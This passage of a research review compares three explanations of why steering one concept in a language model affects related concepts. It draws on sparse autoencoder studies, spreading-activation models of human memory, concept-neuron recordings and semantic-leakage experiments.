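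The penalty on the sum of activations was expected to pick out the model's own features. The vector for a text about butter, for example, is (1, 1.73). A dictionary with the two axes as its features can rebuild this vector exactly, but the activations add up to 2.73. A dictionary that contains the butter direction needs only one feature with an activation of 2, so the penalty is smaller. The encoder and decoder directions can differ, so the bread feature can also stay inactive on this text even though the decoder directions for bread and butter overlap.

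*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) supports this expectation with a theorem. If a sparse dictionary describes a model's activity exactly and its features occur in every combination, any other efficient dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe an input. The original features are therefore not just one of many equally good descriptions.

But some concepts don't occur in every combination. The name "Lily", for example, always comes with the concept of a female name. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as the sum of two orthogonal directions of length 1, one for female names and one for that name. Two separate features would have activations that add up to 2, but a single feature along the combined direction would need an activation of only 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that merging a general concept into a specific one in this way lowers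 the training loss. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), the general feature then becomes "female names except Lily". A detector that uses this feature misses Lily, and steering toward Lily also steers toward female names in general.

Dictionaries can also split one concept over several features, and larger dictionaries tend to do this more. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole. Someone who erases only one of these features may find the concept still present and wrongly conclude that a neighbouring concept restored it.

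Researchers have tried to repair both faults. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) puts specific features under general ones, so that "corgi" can be active only if "dog" is. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as different degrees of one concept leaking into several features, and penalises the leak during training. Repair is harder for a concept such as temperature, because it varies continuously. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders often spread such a concept over many features, each covering part of a curve. Steering with one of these features can move the model's activations off the curve instead of along it.

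### The "coffee" features

Even a clean feature is misleading if its label is wrong. Researchers usually have a second language model write the labels, based on texts that activate each feature. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested such labels on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

Some features behaved as labelled. One in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

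A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. The feature seems to represent the letters "coff". Anyone who trusted the label would have mistaken this link in spelling for spillover from the concept of coffee to the concept of coffins.

Two more features, in layers 6 and 19, had exactly the same label. All three responded to different parts of a text about coffee and had different effects when used for steering. Layer 18 had five coffee features with slightly different labels, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each one. The intended feature responded most strongly to its own set in only two of the five cases. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone.

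Ronge and colleagues found that steering sometimes produced a neighbour of the labelled concept. At low strength, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only when they doubled the strength. A feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" produced an American robin. On the separability view, these features may represent something broader than their labels, such as sport or birds. But the results would look the same if tennis and soccer shared part of their directions, and Ronge and colleagues don't identify the cause. They chose their examples to show that such failures are easy to find, so the study doesn't measure how common the failures are.

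### Spillover should shrink with better extraction

If spillover is error, it should fall as researchers balance their contrasting texts, check what a feature responds to and train better dictionaries. It should also fall in models with more dimensions for the same number of features. Whatever remains should mostly link concepts that have little to do with each other, since these can share space with the least harm to the model's performance. It should also differ between training runs, as it did in the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues when the features were uncorrelated. If related concepts instead overlap because of their meanings, spillover between close neighbours should survive these improvements.

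Spillover from a crude direction is consistent with both views, because texts that mix related concepts can produce it even if the concepts are separable. If a refined direction causes less spillover but also has less effect on its own concept, the result is still ambiguous, because the refinement may have removed something the concepts share. The clearest support for separability would be a refined direction that changes its own concept as strongly as the crude one did but changes related concepts much less.

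## The view that activity spreads from one concept to another

On the spreading view, spillover comes mainly from later processing, so it can occur even between orthogonal directions. The spillover could be one-way, because the network could learn a computation that leads from "stork" to "baby" without learning the reverse. It would also happen in steps, so a researcher could interrupt it partway through.

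### The model of Collins and Loftus

Spreading activation began in the 1960s as Ross Quillian's plan for a computer program. The program was meant to represent human knowledge of word meanings and search outward from two or more concepts until the paths met. *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (Collins and Loftus, 1975) extended Quillian's theory to explain experiments on people, including priming experiments.

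Each concept in the model is a node, and weighted links connect it to others. Reading "lion" activates its node, which passes activation to its neighbours, and they pass some of it on. Stronger links carry more activation. In *Interaction of Dual Primes in Lexical Decision*, Sungaila derived from the theory the hypothesis that activation adds up when it reaches a node from several others. When a node's activation reaches a threshold, the person recognises the word. A related word shown first, called the prime, partly activates the target word's node, so the target needs less input to be recognised. Activation weakens with distance, and it fades once the person stops processing the prime.

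Suppose every link passes on half of a node's activation. If "lion" has an activation of 1, "tiger" receives 0.5 and "stripes" receives 0.25 through "tiger". If the person has also just read "zebra", which has its own link to "stripes", then "stripes" receives another 0.5, for a total of 0.75. If the threshold is 1, the word "stripes" on the page has to add only the remaining 0.25.

### The fan effect

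*Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes experiments that suggest a limit on how much activation a concept can send out. People memorised 26 facts such as "a lawyer is in the park", in which each person and each place appeared one, two or three times, and then judged whether they had studied a given sentence. On average, they took 1.17 seconds to recognise a fact if its place appeared only in that fact, and 1.25 seconds if its place appeared in three facts. This slowing is called the fan effect, and a concept's fan is the number of links that leave it. If the links share a limited supply of activation, each link carries less when there are more of them.

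New links also weakened old ones. People who had learned invented facts about famous figures, such as that Napoleon was from India, took longer to confirm true facts about them. *Similarity comes at a cost* found that the fan effect also occurs with concepts that people already associate, not only with arbitrary pairings made up for an experiment.

In another experiment that Anderson describes, activation seems to have spread to a concept that was irrelevant to the question people were asked. They learned pairs of sentences such as "the doctor touched the debutante" and "the doctor amused the lawyer", then judged whether a verb and a noun came from the same sentence. They were slower to reject "touched lawyer", and more likely to accept it by mistake, than when the two sentences had different subjects. Activation from "touched" and "lawyer" could meet at "doctor", the subject of both sentences.

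### The ACT-R equation

Anderson later developed ACT-R, a framework for computer models of human thought that gives this idea a precise form. The activation of an item i in memory is

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

The base level B_i is higher for items that the person has used often or recently. W_j is the share of attention that goes to cue j, and S_ji is the strength of the association from the cue to the item:

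S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

S is the maximum strength. The *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) counts every cue as linked to itself, so a cue with one link to another item has a fan of 2.

Suppose S is 2 and, on this count, "stork" has two links and "baby" has six. The strength from "stork" to "baby" is then 2 − ln 2 = 1.31, and the strength from "baby" to "stork" is 2 − ln 6 = 0.21. In ACT-R, retrieval time is proportional to e^(−A_i), so if the prime gets all the attention, "stork" cuts the time to retrieve "baby" by 73 percent, while "baby" cuts the time to retrieve "stork" by 19 percent. The difference in response times would be smaller, because people also need time to read the target and press a key.

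With S = 2, the formula gives a negative strength at a fan of 8, so a cue with that many links would slow the retrieval of its associates. The formula also gives all of a cue's links the same strength, but Anderson found that a link's share of the practice mattered more than the number of links. When a fact had taken up half of people's practice with a concept, they recognised it about equally fast whether they knew two facts about the concept or four.

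Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg (2026), in *Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework*, replaced ACT-R's hand-coded links with cosine similarities between word vectors from two neural networks, Word2Vec and BERT. They compared several versions with human response times from a large priming dataset. The version that matched best reduced the spread of activation by an approximation of the fan effect. How much one word primes another may therefore depend on its other associates as well as on how similar the two words are.

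### Priming through an intermediate concept

The spreading view predicts that "lion" will prime "stripes", a result that is hard to explain by overlap alone. It also predicts that such mediated priming will be weaker than direct priming, because the activation has further to travel, and experiments have found that it is.

Balota and Lorch (1986) found the effect when people read the target aloud but not when they decided whether it was a word. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, found it in the word-decision task too. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since few people who see "lion" would expect "stripes" next.

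The ACT-R equation does not account for mediated priming unless "lion" has its own link to "stripes", because only the cues in a person's attention send out activation. In Collins and Loftus's model, "tiger" can pass the activation it receives from "lion" on to "stripes".

### Priming that is stronger in one order

Evidence that priming has a direction came from a task in which people heard a word and then named the ink colour of a printed word. Naming took longer when the two words were associated, apparently because the heard word activated the printed one, which competed with the name of the colour. *Semantic facilitation in lexical decision as a function of prime-target association* (Koriat, 1981) reports that in a study by Warren this delay occurred only when the association ran from the heard word to the printed one.

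Koriat used Warren's word pairs in a different task, in which 24 people decided whether the target was a word. On average, 40 percent of people reply to the first word of a pair with the second, and only 2 percent reply to the second with the first. If priming followed these links, it should have nearly disappeared when Koriat swapped prime and target. But the first time people saw the pairs, priming was 26 milliseconds in the forward order and 28 in the backward order.

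Priming changed during the experiment in a way these averages don't show. In the first block of trials, backward pairs produced clear priming and forward pairs produced little. By the fourth block, nearly all the priming came from forward pairs. Koriat suggested that an unexpected target brings the prime back to mind, and that people learn with practice to anticipate the target. Neither process is an automatic spread from prime to target. Koriat also found no more priming from strong associates than from weak ones, a problem for a theory of weighted links. But according to Meghdadi and colleagues, analyses of much larger datasets strongly support a graded effect.

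The direction of priming is clearer when people read the target aloud, which gives them less reason to check whether it is related to the prime. Kahan, Neely and Forsythe (1999), in *Dissociated backward priming effects in lexical decision and pronunciation tasks*, used backward pairs such as "baby" then "stork", with the target following the prime by 150 or 500 milliseconds. When people read the target aloud, these pairs produced priming at 150 milliseconds but not at 500. *Forward versus backward semantic priming* tracked people's hand movements during word decisions and found that the forward effect emerged earlier than the backward one. Priming in people can therefore be stronger in one direction, but how much stronger depends on the task and the timing.

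### How overlapping patterns can produce both effects

Lerner and colleagues regard spreading activation as a description of what happens in memory, not as a mechanism. Their network produces both mediated and one-way priming from patterns whose overlap is the same in both directions.

The network has 500 units, and related concepts share some of their active units. Once the network settles into the pattern for a concept, the connections from the active units gradually weaken until they can no longer sustain it. Because of noise, some units stay active longer than others, and these draw the network into another pattern that includes them. The network therefore moves from one concept to another, usually a related one, without new input.

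After reading "lion", the network may jump to "tiger" before "stripes" appears. The pattern for "tiger" overlaps with that for "stripes", so the network recognises "stripes" sooner. The network took 48 simulated milliseconds to recognise a word after a strongly related prime, 65 after a moderately related one, 79 after one related only through another concept, and 90 after an unrelated one.

Jumps can also be more likely in one direction than the other. Suppose "kitten" overlaps only with "cat", while "cat" overlaps equally with "kitten" and three other concepts. The network would nearly always jump to "cat" from "kitten", but only about a quarter of its jumps from "cat" would go to "kitten". In a simulation based on human word associations, the network went from "kitten" to "cat" almost nine times as often as the reverse. At short intervals between the two words, the network has had little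 time to jump, so priming depends mainly on overlap and is similar in both orders. At longer intervals, it may have jumped to another concept, which weakens backward priming. This fits the results for reading aloud.

Lerner and colleagues chose the overlaps by hand to imitate human associations. Their simulations therefore show that overlap and fatigue are enough to produce these effects, but not that a network would learn the right overlaps from experience. Lerner and colleagues also accept that some concepts may activate each other without overlap. One-way or mediated spillover in a language model would show that processing matters, but the links might still depend on overlap.

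### Spread through the layers of a transformer

A transformer's connections do not tire, but it does process a vector in steps. When a researcher adds αv to h at one layer, the later blocks receive a different input and so add something different to the vector. For a small α, the total change in h at a later layer is approximately

α(v + Mv)

where the matrix M describes how the blocks in between respond to a small change. If w is the direction of another concept at the later layer, the reading of that concept changes by

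α(w · v + w · Mv)

The term w · v is the overlap between the two directions, and w · Mv is the contribution of the later blocks. Overlap is symmetric, but w · Mv can be large when v · Mw is zero. For example, a block might add "baby" when it detects "stork" but not "stork" when it detects "baby". M also depends on the text, so the same two concepts may have a strong link in one sentence and none in another. Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of steering from how a change propagates through later layers.

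Suppose that a model represents lion, tiger and stripes along orthogonal directions. One block adds half of the lion reading to the tiger reading, and a later block adds half of the tiger reading to the stripes reading. All three readings start at zero, and a researcher steers toward lion with α = 2 before either block runs:

| | Lion reading | Tiger reading | Stripes reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| After steering | 2 | 0 | 0 |
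| After the lion–tiger block | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After the tiger–stripes block | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Erasing tiger between the two blocks would keep the stripes reading at zero. Steering toward lion only after the first block would change neither tiger nor stripes. If the blocks came in the opposite order, steering would raise the tiger reading but not the stripes reading, because the block that connects tiger with stripes would run before the tiger reading rose. A cleaner lion direction would not prevent this spillover, since the directions in the example do not overlap.

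### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a path of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by its developer, Anthropic. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the sentence with "Austin". To find out how, they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features and estimated how much each feature contributed to later ones.

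Features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features that made "Austin" a likelier answer. The researchers then replaced the activity of the Texas features with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is stronger evidence for the intermediate step than the estimated contributions, because the estimates came from a simplified substitute for the model. The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

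The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin resembles the one from "lion" through "tiger" to "stripes", except that the sentence about Dallas calls for the intermediate step. In Collins and Loftus's model, activation spreads to "tiger" whether or not the person needs it. The features for Texas led to Austin in combination with features for capitals, which might be inactive in a text about football in Dallas. The experiment shows that a language model can connect concepts in steps, but not that steering toward Dallas would generally bring up Austin.

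### Where the analogy fails

In human memory, activation fades within seconds, but there is no such decay in a single run through a transformer's layers. Whatever a block adds to the vector stays there unless a later block cancels it, and attention can retrieve information from hundreds of tokens earlier. Researchers often add the steering direction at every token, which is more like showing someone the prime continuously than once.

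Anderson allows activation to flow either way along a link, but in a transformer it can move only to later layers and later tokens. If "tiger" first becomes active in a late layer, it can't affect earlier layers unless the model outputs a word that reflects it and then takes that word as input. The number of layers also limits how many steps activation can spread before the model outputs each word.

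A transformer also has no fixed supply of activation that a concept must divide among its associates. A block can respond to "baby" by activating many features as strongly as it would activate one. Something like a fan effect could still appear in the output, because next-token probabilities must add up to 1. A word with many likely successors leaves less probability for each of them, even if activity inside the model does not weaken as it spreads.

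### What the three views predict

All three explanations could apply to the same pair of concepts. The directions for bread and butter might overlap partly because both are foods and partly because a researcher's texts about bread often mentioned butter, and later layers might then strengthen the link. An accidental overlap at one layer can also cause activity to spread at the next, because a block that responds to lion will respond somewhat to any concept whose direction overlaps with lion's.

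Taken separately, the views make different predictions about spillover:

| | Overlap in meaning | Separable concepts and error | Spreading activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradedness | Stronger between concepts that are closer in meaning or occur together more often | Varies with accidental overlap, though unbalanced texts can make it look like relatedness | Stronger along well-learned links and weaker after more steps |
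| Symmetry | Roughly equal both ways | Equal both ways if crowding is the cause, but unbalanced texts can distort one direction and not the other | Often stronger one way |
| Intermediate steps | None needed, so the effect is present as soon as the direction changes | None needed | Appears in later layers and weakens if a researcher removes the concept in between |
| Better features | Persists between close neighbours | Shrinks toward zero | Persists even between orthogonal directions |

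## Whether the links are graded and follow human associations

All three views allow some links to be stronger than others, so a graded effect doesn't by itself favour any of them. Knowing what the strength of a link depends on is more informative. If links follow shared properties, "goat" should activate "sheep" more than "stork" activates "baby". If they follow association, the reverse could be true. Psychologists have used word pairs to test this in people, and neuroscientists have recorded single neurons. Most of the comparable evidence on language models comes from their outputs.

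### Which word pairs produce priming

A 2003 review sorted priming experiments by the kind of relation between the words and found automatic priming from association as well as from shared meaning.

The best evidence for association came from pairs such as "lion" and "stripes". Synonyms, antonyms and pairs such as "hammer" and "nail" instead supported an explanation based on shared features. Members of the same category that aren't associated, such as "pig" and "fox", produced no automatic priming when people read the words, although some experiments with spoken words found an effect. A pig shares far more properties with a fox than a lion does with stripes, so if priming depended only on the number of shared properties, it would be stronger for "pig" and "fox".

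The review also showed that the usual measure of association separates weak links poorly. About 2 percent of people reply "sad" to "weep", and about 2 percent reply "system" to "cycle", but the two links are probably not equally strong. "System" is only the eighth most common reply to "cycle", while "sad" is the second most common reply to "weep", where 92 percent of people reply "cry" and leave little room for any other answer. For the same reason, a score of zero doesn't prove that two words are unassociated, and some of the pairs that psychologists chose as purely similar may also be associated.

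### Neurons that respond to associated concepts

Response times cannot show whether two concepts share neurons. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) looked for shared neurons in 49 people with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the patients' seizures began, and fine wires at the tips recorded individual neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region essential for memory that includes the hippocampus. Some neurons there respond to one person or place in many forms, such as different photographs of an actress and her written and spoken name.

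In each of 99 sessions, a patient saw about 100 pictures of familiar people and places. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient only had to report whether it showed a person. The researchers found 261 units that responded to more than one picture, with an average of three pictures per unit. Of these units, 129 were single neurons and 132 were signals that may have combined several neurons.

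The researchers measured association in two ways. Twelve patients rated how closely 10 to 15 of the pictures were related, on a scale from 0 to 10. For the larger set, they used a search engine to compare the number of web pages that mentioned both names with the numbers for each name alone. On the web measure, pairs of pictures that both activated a unit were more strongly associated than pairs in which only one did. The patients' ratings gave the same result for single neurons. One neuron responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives, but not to another relative.

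Neither the similarity between the pictures nor the fame of the people in them explained the result. Broad categories didn't explain it either, since when a neuron responded to two actors, for example, those actors tended to be more closely associated than other pairs of actors.

The links were graded, but only coarsely. A unit that responded to one picture had about a 1 percent chance of also responding to a second if the two were weakly associated. That chance rose with the strength of the association and levelled off at about 4 percent, so even strongly associated concepts shared few neurons. If every concept activated the same number of neurons equally strongly, an overlap of 4 percent would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.04, far below the 0.5 between bread and butter in the two-dimensional example.

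### Why the timing counts against recall

A neuron might represent only one of two associated people and respond to the other because the picture reminds the patient of the first, but the responses seem too early for that. In an earlier study, neurons in the same region responded after 409 milliseconds on average when people recalled an image from a cue, about 130 milliseconds later than when they saw the image. De Falco and colleagues found an average of only 253 milliseconds, and the timing of a neuron's responses to different pictures typically differed by 78 milliseconds. The patients also had no reason to think about how the 100 pictures were related.

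The timing therefore suggests that the neurons were tuned to both concepts. It does not rule out recall in every case, because the delays being compared come from two studies and varied widely within each. It is also weaker evidence against automatic spreading, which could be faster than deliberate recall.

In their review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) report a similar result for new associations. When people learned to pair two unrelated concepts, about half of the neurons' responses to the newly paired concept came with no detectable extra delay. Quian Quiroga also worked on the 2016 study, and he and Arruda defend its interpretation against a recent proposal that such neurons respond to shared visual features. They object that the evidence for this proposal came from showing each picture only once, and that the responses were too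 late for visual perception. They also describe a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films.

Their review also implies a limit on what we can learn about priming from these neurons. It proposes that the hippocampus stores arbitrary links from personal experience, while the cortex stores general knowledge in a more orderly hierarchy. Few researchers have recorded single neurons in the anterior temporal lobe, which seems to be essential for word meaning. The links between "bread" and "butter" might be quite different there.

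### Links that appear only when the task needs them

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, found neurons that responded to a second concept late and only under certain conditions. Twelve patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?", saw two pictures one after the other, and chose the picture that answered the question. The researchers identified 61 concept neurons, each of which responded to one of four pictures and to questions that named what that picture showed.

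One neuron that responded to a picture of a tie also responded to a strawberry if the patient had just seen the tie and had to compare the two. Of the 61 neurons, 33 showed this kind of response, about 400 milliseconds later than their response to the preferred picture.

The effect disappeared when patients saw the same kind of sequence but only had to count red crosses on the screen. There was also no reliable response when they were asked which picture was brighter, which requires no thought about the objects. The effect disappeared again when they had to compare both pictures with a third object named in the question. But if that object was the tie, some neurons that preferred the tie responded again during both of the following pictures.

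This looks more like the deliberate recall that De Falco and colleagues argued against than like automatic spreading. The two results are compatible, however. Bausch and colleagues selected neurons that responded to only one of the four pictures, which excluded any that responded to two. Their concepts also had no particular association with each other. Concepts with a long-standing association may share a few neurons, while attention can temporarily connect almost any two concepts. A language model could likewise have both overlapping directions and attention blocks that bring in a concept only when it is relevant to the context.

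### Priming tests on language models

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, adapted the human experiment for BERT, an early transformer that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides. They took 2,112 target words, each with a related and an unrelated prime, from a large collection of human priming data. They then put the prime in front of a sentence with a gap. For example, they compared the probability of "pilot" in "I want to become a …" after "airplane" and after "table". Their measure was

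facilitation = log₂ P(target | related prime) − log₂ P(target | unrelated prime)

A value of 1 means that the target is twice as likely after the related prime.

Each target appeared in eleven sentences, from a neutral one that fit any word to ones that left little doubt about the missing word. Facilitation was largest in the neutral sentence and shrank as the sentences became more informative. People also show less priming in sentences that strongly suggest a particular word.

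In the most informative sentences, related primes often made the target less likely. In a sentence about cooking eggs, a missing item and toast, the larger version of BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the prime "meteorite". After "pork", "bacon" was no longer among the five likeliest words. A link that only passed activity from "pork" to "bacon" would not have this effect unless it strengthened the competing words even more. A priming effect in the output therefore depends on the rest of the sentence as well as on the two concepts.

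In the neutral sentence, BERT showed the most facilitation for synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category, such as "bed" and "sofa", and less for words that form a phrase, such as "stomach" and "ache". The pairs in the collection came from association norms, so the category members were also associates. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the finding that "pig" does not automatically prime "fox".

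In *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, Digutsch and Kosinski (2023) found a similar preference in GPT-3, a later model. Related pairs such as "lime" and "lemon" produced more activation than "sour" and "lemon" or "tourist" and "lemon". Similarity in meaning predicted the activation better than co-occurrence, and it was a stronger predictor for GPT-3 than for people. The model's links resembled human ones but seemed to depend more on shared meaning.

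Priming also fades differently in people and models. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compared the two on repetition priming, in which the same word appears twice. The 40 human participants classified words as living or nonliving. They responded faster to repeated words, but this advantage shrank as the gap between repetitions grew. In base models, which have been trained only to predict text, the effect did not fade with distance, which fits the fact that transformers have no built-in decay. Models trained further to follow instructions were more sensitive to distance, but repetition made some of them perform worse, which never happened in people.

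### Related but wrong words

Even when a word makes no sense in its sentence, people process it more easily if it fits the topic. In a story about a visit to an art museum, for example, the narrator might wait in a long "painting" or a long "toothbrush" instead of a long "line". Neither word makes sense, but "painting" produces a smaller N400, a brain signal of processing difficulty.

Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, gave the sentences from three such experiments to eight transformers and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the related and unrelated wrong words. The related word was significantly more probable in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and experiment. The exception was BERT on one set of sentences.

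Some psychologists attribute the human N400 effect to a separate associative mechanism. Michaelov and Bergen reply that a system trained only to predict can produce the same effect, so the results do not require such a mechanism. This is a good argument against inferring two mechanisms from the brain signal alone, but it does not show how the models make their predictions. A network might predict text partly by passing activity between associated concepts, in which case the two explanations would be compatible.

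### Semantic leakage

GPT-4o was given a sentence about someone who likes yellow and asked to complete the next one with the person's job. It answered "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage, in which a concept in the prompt influences a part of the answer it should not affect.

To measure this leakage, they ran each prompt with and without the concept. In this example, the control would ask only for the person's job. A separate language model compared both completions with the word "yellow". A prompt scored 1 if the completion with the concept was closer to "yellow", 0 if the control was closer, and 0.5 if they were equally close. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage, where 50 percent means no leakage.

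Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts about colours, animals, food, jobs and other topics and tested 13 models from the GPT and Llama families. Every model leaked, with average rates from 61 to 86 percent. They chose prompts likely to cause leakage, so these figures don't show how common it is in ordinary use. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also judged completions from two of the models. Their judgements gave a rate of 67 percent for the largest Llama 3 model, one of the two.

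The rate depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity. GPT-4 scored 61 percent by one method and 84 percent by another. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) found that predictions of people's reading times and N400 responses were similarly sensitive to the choice of measure. Only two of 20 statistical models gave weak evidence that association mattered, and in one of those, people appeared to read associated words more slowly.

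The Leak-Rate also measures how often the completion moves toward the concept, not how far. A strong link that changes the answer completely and a weak one that changes it slightly both score 1, so a high Leak-Rate is not evidence that links are graded.

Translation gave a clearer result. GPT-4o still leaked when Gonen and colleagues wrote the concept part of the prompt in Chinese or Hebrew and the rest in English. Human judges' leak rates were between 71 and 78 percent for these mixed prompts and for prompts entirely in Chinese or Hebrew. A link based on spelling, like the one between "coffee" and "coffin", would be unlikely to survive translation.

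### Leakage in small models

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested whether smaller models leak less because they have learned fewer associations. It compared four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colours, scoring each prompt set with two measures of similarity. The smallest model had the lowest leakage rate in three of the four comparisons, but the 7-billion-parameter model also leaked less than the 3-billion-parameter one in three.

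*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites Smilga's study as evidence that larger models leak more, but the results are less clear. The 3-billion-parameter model often just repeated the colour, for example by putting tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. The smallest model often gave the same completion whatever the colour, such as a tree in the yard of a black, green, brown or orange house. Its low leak rate may reflect how little it used the first part of the prompt, not weaker links between concepts.

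### How a sensible prediction can look like priming

Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger relation between prompt and completion than one would expect in natural text. But the Leak-Rate compares a model only with itself, not with natural text. Writers usually have a reason for putting two sentences together, so a model that predicts text well should produce some connection between them.

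Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people in stories drives a school bus. Suppose also that when a writer mentions that someone likes yellow just before giving the person's job, the two are connected in a tenth of cases, and that in a fifth of those the job is driving a school bus. The correct probability of "school bus driver" is then

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.021

That is 21 times the usual probability, although the predictor has made no mistake. If no other job is more likely, a model that always picks the most likely answer will output "school bus driver" every time. Gonen and colleagues found that the Llama models did leak most when they always chose the most likely token.

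Some leaks are harder to justify as good predictions. When a prompt described a woman who got cold feet when it was her turn to speak, GPT-4o wrote that she had an injured ankle the next day. The idiom has nothing to do with feet, but its literal meaning seems to have influenced the answer.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), instructions to avoid a concept removed nearly all direct mentions of it, but the resulting text was still closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it. However, avoiding a word is a different task from avoiding its associates, and a model could reasonably take the instruction as a clue to the topic.

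### When the concept belongs to someone else

Leakage might also occur because the model builds a profile of one person, guessing from a fondness for koalas that the person has other unusual tastes. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by telling nine models, for example, that Henry likes koalas and then asking for Michael's favourite food. Across 246 such prompts, every model still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. A profile of one person therefore cannot explain the effect, although a reader might still expect consecutive sentences to share a theme.

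Their second experiment measured how far the answer about a person's gender moved. They chose 124 concepts stereotypically linked to women or men, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. The person either used the concept, for example by shopping at the store, or merely encountered it, for example by walking past. When the person only encountered a concept associated with women, the share of answers identifying the person as female rose from 14 to 35 percent.

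Chen and colleagues also measured the odds of "she" against "he" as the next word in four base models. Averaged over all concepts, using the concept, for example by shopping at the store, multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2. Merely encountering it multiplied them by about 1.9. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the second effect was 81 percent as large as the first.

Almost anyone might walk past a cosmetics store, so a sensible predictor should distinguish more sharply between a customer and a passer-by. This makes the result better evidence for an associative link than the school bus result, but it is not conclusive, because writers may choose which shops to mention with their characters in mind. Chen and colleagues had a measure of how strongly each concept is associated with women or men, but they used it only to check their labels. They did not report whether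 more strongly gendered concepts had a larger effect, which a test of graded links would require.

### What answers reveal about internal links

Language models can describe human associations quite well. Kinney, in *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, asked two versions of Google's Gemini which of 4,988 words were related and built networks from the answers. In 423,889 trials from a priming experiment, people responded more slowly when more links separated the two words. All 32 networks predicted this to some degree, and those from the smaller version of Gemini predicted it best. But the models produced these links on request, so the networks may not show how the models link concepts internally, just as a network that a person drew up from a dictionary would not show how that person's memory works.

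*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far eight models' word associations reflect their internal geometry, using 5,000 nouns as cues. In one task, a model chose the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16. In the other, it named any five words it associated with the cue. The researchers counted two cues as similar if they drew similar responses, then compared these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' internal vectors.

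The models' choices from a list matched their internal geometry much better than their free associations did. The choices also helped predict the cosines for held-out words, even after the researchers accounted for the average geometry of the other models. A model's answers therefore contain information about its own internal similarities.

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Free answers can be any word, so two cues seldom draw the same ones, whereas the lists covered every pair of nouns. The difference may therefore not mean that the cosines reflect similarity in meaning more than association. The method also cannot detect a one-way link. If "stork" leads to "baby" but the two cues otherwise draw different responses, the method counts them as dissimilar.

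Results from a single task may not generalise either. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues used three methods from psychology to map how people and a version of GPT-3 organise concepts. The maps agreed across methods for people but not for the model. Later models may be more consistent, but the result is a reason not to treat one set of answers as a map of a model's internal links.

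The leak from "yellow" to "school bus driver" is consistent with all three views. The leakage studies did not test whether the effect is equally strong in the opposite order, and such a test would help distinguish overlap from a learned one-way step. Changing the prompt also changes what a good predictor should expect. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the prompt fixed and steering one concept inside the model, because the text then gives no new reason to expect the other concept.

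## Whether similar directions predict the side effects of steering

If steering one concept affects another because their directions overlap, the cosine between those directions should predict the effect. Two research groups have tested this on hundreds of pairs or more, and their results seem to conflict. One group moved words along scales such as kind–cruel and found side effects proportional to the cosine. The other steered the behaviour of chat models and found that the cosine predicted little.

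### Moving words along scales

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) starts with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as kind–cruel, foolish–wise and soft–hard. Psychologists have collected ratings like these since the 1950s and have repeatedly found that dozens of scales reduce to about three, which measure roughly how good, how strong and how active something is. For example, words that people rate as soft tend to be rated as kind too.

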